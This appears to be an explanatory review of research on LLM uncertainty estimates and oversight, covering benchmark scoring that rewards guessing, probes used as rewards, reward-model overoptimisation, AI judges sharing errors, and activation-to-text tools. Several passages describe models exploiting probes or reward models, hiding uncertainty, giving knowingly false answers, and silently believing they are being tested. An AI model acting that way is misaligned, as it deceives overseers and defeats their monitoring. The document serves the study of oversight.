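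Larger models abstain more when the prompt states higher stakes, but not enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt stated how much credit the model would get for abstaining, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

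### Why models guess

Part of the reason may be how developers grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under this grading c is zero, so guessing is always the best strategy. In the paper's example, model A admits when it is unsure, and model B is the same except that it always guesses. B gets some of its guesses right, so it scores higher. Developers who choose training methods and models by such scores will tend to choose B.

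Two OpenAI models show how this works in practice. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues report the following results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that the researchers examined gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

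Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting a remedy that works. The 2026 paper tests a simple one, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but with 1 point off for each mistake, it raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that existing benchmarks state the penalty for mistakes in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain.

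The mathematics proves that guessing maximises accuracy, but the researchers did not train models under different grading schemes, so they have not shown that benchmark scores made today's models guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It reports that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

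OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, argues that false answers are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This prevents only the errors the model is uncertain about, so better incentives to abstain would do little about self-consistent errors unless training also teaches the model to recognise them.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. One measure is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, among those it doesn't answer correctly. In the SimpleQA results above, that share is 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini. A low share alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

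## Using the estimates to oversee and train models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring should reveal whether a system is making mistakes, attempting unauthorised actions or following a strategy that nobody approved. An uncertainty estimate helps mainly with detecting mistakes. To do this, it has to keep working after developers train a model on it, and it can't depend on whether the model reports its own uncertainty. It should also reveal mistakes that the overseer, often another language model, would make too.

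### Doubts that a model does not report

Stated confidence depends most on the model's cooperation. The Brier reward of Damani and colleagues gives a model the most reward for stating its true confidence, but only on questions whose answers someone can check. When nobody can check the answer, a model loses no reward by overstating its confidence, and a model that gives a false answer on purpose can claim to be 95% sure of it.

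Overseers can look for the missing doubts in a model's written reasoning, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic that this will work less well as models improve, because they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

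Probes and last-layer posteriors don't need the model's cooperation, because they use vectors that the model has to compute anyway. Disagreement depends partly on cooperation, because a model that hides its uncertainty can give the same false answer in every sample but can't control what other models answer.

### Rewarding a model with a probe

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of outputs, and checking the facts in each one on the web is expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced most of that checking with probes.

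The researchers started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, wrote the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to label each one supported or false. The researchers then trained two monitoring probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the chance that the claim is false. On validation data, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

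When that probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt that asks it to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, estimate whether a retraction or a correction has resolved the problem. Their output provides the main part of the reward:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe's score.

The original Gemma judges legibility and relevance in words. Without these judgments, the model could earn a high reward for text that scores well on the probe but is useless to a reader.

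The complete system, which picks the best of 32 attempts at each repair, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma model. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model made 90. Inserting the repairs into the text as the model wrote it lowered the number to 55, apparently because the model was more careful after seeing its earlier claims corrected. The repairs themselves removed a net 13 more, leaving 42.

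Training therefore changed the model's ordinary writing much less than one would think from the headline figure. The untrained Gemma already achieved a reduction of roughly 30% with the same monitoring probes and its own repairs inserted. About half of the benefit came from using probes as monitors, without reinforcement learning.

The monitor caught 56% of the false claims that the trained model still made, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Gemma corrected 22% of the caught claims, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%, so it fixed about a third of all the false claims that were left after training.

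The main argument for the method is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes did it for about $3,800, roughly 90 times less per repair. They also outperformed another cheap method, asking Gemma to rate its own repairs from 1 to 10. When each was used to choose among 256 repairs by the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's.

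The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not avoid errors by saying less. Its MMLU score fell by two points, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less.

One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results. If Gemini labels a false claim as true, the probe learns to do the same, and the evaluation then counts the claim as true. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

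### Why the probe reads a frozen copy

The reward probes do not read the activations of the model in training. They read those of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the same text. If y is the text, f the probe, θ the current weights and θ₀ the original ones, the two possible rewards are

f(h(y; θ)) and f(h(y; θ₀)).

If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, a change in the weights can raise the score by leading the model to write a better repair, or by altering the activations so that the probe gives a bad repair a high score. If the probe reads the activations of a frozen model instead, the activations for a given text never change, so the model being trained can raise its score only by writing something different.

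Training can still change the text in ways that exploit the probe's mistakes, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model produce more of whatever scores well. Cheang and colleagues found that probes do poorly on false answers that rest on strong associations. If the original model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, a "correction" that changes his birthplace to Chicago might earn a high reward, and training would then reinforce it. A probe used only for monitoring would miss the error but not reinforce it. As the model changes, its text also looks less and less like the probe's training data, and probes often fail on unfamiliar data.

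Some critics reject the approach altogether because they think overseers need some tools that are never used in training, much as a teacher needs exam questions that the students have not practised. A commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum discussion, argues that the approach could avoid this problem only if people could interpret every component of the model correctly. Since they can't, the commenter expects the selection pressure to shift to the parts that nobody fully understands.

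Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the work, says that the probe still works as a monitor after training, and there is some evidence for this. The reward probes chose equally good repairs whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's, though this test used a single training run. The monitoring probes, which training never directly rewarded or penalised, still flagged claims with 85% precision. But their AUROC of 0.94 came from the original model's activations and from claims that Gemini had marked out, so we can't compare the two figures to measure how much accuracy the monitor lost.

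Training also lasted only 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues write that the model found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, and that further training could plausibly change this. Their results support using a probe as a reward for a short time, with the probe run on a frozen copy of the model. A developer who trains for longer would need to keep checking samples against real evidence and keep other monitors out of the reward.

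### What a model finds when it optimises against a probe

A related study shows what can go wrong even when the frozen copy works as intended. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write practice problems for other models. A problem is most useful when the solver only sometimes gets it right, so for maths and coding they aimed for problems that the solver gets right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver eight times on every candidate is slow, so they did this once for a large set of problems, trained a probe on the results, and used the probe's score as the reward. The probe reads the activations of a frozen reference model, as in the Goodfire study, which shares an author with this one.

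The probes were mediocre classifiers, with balanced accuracy between 0.59 and 0.66 (guessing gives 0.5). Even so, the share of coding problems in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion parameters and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. Wolf and colleagues measured these shares by running the solver on new problems, so the gains did not come from the model simply learning to fool the probe.

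For the smaller solver, training on its actual results worked less well than training on the probe's scores. It reached 14.0% and took about 54,000 solver attempts, while the probe's training data took about 23,000. The probe may have worked better because it gives each problem a graded score, while eight attempts give only a noisy yes or no.

The researchers also found that a probe's accuracy poorly predicts whether it will work as a reward. A probe can classify a varied test set well and still give nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes, so reinforcement learning has almost no difference in reward to learn from. They therefore chose between probes by measuring how much the reward varied across the untrained model's outputs.

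The gains came with a loss of variety. For the smaller solver, 74% of the trained model's coding problems were about sorting or ordering, whereas the original model's most common topic made up 32% of its problems. Training had pushed the model towards a type of problem that the probe scored highly. A model trained to write factual answers could narrow in the same way, towards safe claims of little use.

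Wolf and colleagues tried to prevent this by training two probes and using the lower of their scores. For the larger solver, the share of the most common topic fell from 67% to 54%, but the share of problems in the target range also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%. For the smaller solver, the most common topic's share fell from 74% to 69%, which was within the margin of error. Both probes read the same frozen model, so neither can correct for information that the model lacks.

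Another remedy was to collect problems that the probe had wrongly scored as useful and train an auxiliary probe on them. In a small experiment, this kept most of the gains without the narrowing. The remedy requires running the solver again, which suggests that a probe used as a reward needs new labels from time to time.

### Ensembles of reward models

Taking the lower of two scores comes from earlier work on reward models. Developers usually train chat models with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If training continues long enough, the chat model starts producing answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call overoptimisation.

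Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

average − λ × variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies these rules to three hypothetical answers, with λ = 0.2. Only the first answer is good.

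| Answer | Scores from three models | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits one model's flaw | 5, 5, 14 | 8 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Exploits a flaw that all three share | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average favours the second answer over the good one, because a single model that badly overrates an answer can raise its average. The other two rules reject the second answer. All three favour the third, because the reward models agree on it. Coste and colleagues state that using the lowest score works only if at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it, because their members tend to make similar errors.

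The other difficulty is that ensembles need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that this is true even when the members are only adapters, and argues for estimating uncertainty from a single, already trained reward model.

A last-layer posterior is a natural candidate. The final layer of a reward model is usually linear, so the reward is r = wᵀf(x, y), where f(x, y) holds the activations for the question and the answer. A Gaussian over w gives the reward a variance of fᵀSf, and a developer could subtract a multiple of its square root:

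cautious reward = w*ᵀf − λ√(fᵀSf).

Penalising a reward model's uncertainty lowers the scores of answers whose activations lie in directions that the human comparisons hardly covered. Overoptimisation often pushes a chat model towards such answers, so the penalty should help. It does not correct errors learned from the comparisons, such as a preference for long answers over accurate ones that raters consistently showed. The chat model could also learn to write answers that resemble those in the comparisons, whether or not they are good.

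Ensembles have a version of this last problem. If developers reward several models for agreeing, their agreement soon stops being evidence that their answer is right.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that share their mistakes.

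Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by both being right. The researchers correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would agree. Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 0.7 on average, on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right option 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on one of the three wrong options 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3% of the time, for a total of 52%. If the two models actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

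Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, using their own knowledge instead of an answer key. The researchers measured each judge's similarity to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

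Some of this correlation exists because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for the accuracy of the evaluated model lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained significant for all nine judges. It was generally weaker for the larger judges, so using a better judge reduces the bias. The study doesn't establish causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's abilities.

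Shared errors are a likely explanation, since Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own. Excluding the judge's own answers, or those of its developer's other models, does not solve this problem if models from different companies give the same wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend using a different measure. This trend is unfavourable because overseers may come to depend more on AI judges while the judges become less independent of the models they judge.

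Differences between models also matter when one trains another. In one experiment, small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled training data for models with 7 to 9 billion. The larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and it rose most on tasks where the two models' mistakes overlapped least. Some of the gain was knowledge new to the larger models. When trained on a small model's labels, a larger model correctly answered 42% of the questions that the small model had got right and that the larger one got wrong even after training on the true answers.

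A probe on a second model's activations comes closer to dealing with shared errors than the other methods in the earlier sections, because it can learn from answers that people have labelled. It can flag an error that the second model would also make, if the activations carry some sign of it. The labels must come from something more reliable than the models, such as a document, an experiment or a person who knows the subject.

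### Honest mistakes and knowingly false answers

Two false answers can look identical but call for different responses. If the model's internal computation supports the false answer, it is an honest mistake, and a better source or more training may fix the mistake. A model can also output an answer it has computed to be false, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that please the user. An overseer who finds that a model has done this has reason to distrust its other answers.

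Most uncertainty estimates cannot distinguish honest mistakes from dishonest answers. A model can repeat either in every sample, so consistency across samples does not separate them. Another model's disagreement can flag both but does not show which is which. A last-layer posterior measures how far a question lies from the training examples, which is not directly related to honesty. Stated confidence is unreliable here because a model that answers dishonestly may also misreport its confidence.

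A probe might do better at telling deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes. Lu found that probes trained to detect correctness often track the model's own judgement of an answer instead. This is usually a defect, because such a probe tends to accept mistakes that the model judges to be true. But it should also give a low score to an answer that the model judges to be false. An overseer who already knows from an outside source that an answer is wrong could therefore use the score to estimate whether the falsehood was deliberate. This would need testing on deliberate falsehoods, since a probe trained on ordinary mistakes may not transfer to them.

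### Translating activations into text

A probe answers only the question that its training labels posed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. One copy of a language model turns an activation h into a written description z. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training minimises the error

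‖h − rebuilt(z)‖².

The first copy learns to include important information in its descriptions because leaving it out makes the activation harder to rebuild. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nobody has to label what the activations mean, but the researchers first train both copies on text summaries to keep the descriptions readable.

The tool has found problems that the model's output did not explain. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

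The descriptions also indicated that Claude sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. There is no direct way to check such a belief, but the descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. An overseer would need to detect this kind of unstated belief to identify a knowingly false answer.

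The main weakness is that the descriptions can contain false statements. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Such errors usually fit the general theme, and a statement that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm their conclusions by other methods. An overseer would have to do the same before accusing a model of deception, because a description such as "the model knows this is false" could be wrong.

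Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to Lindsey, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly because written reasoning may reveal less in the future.
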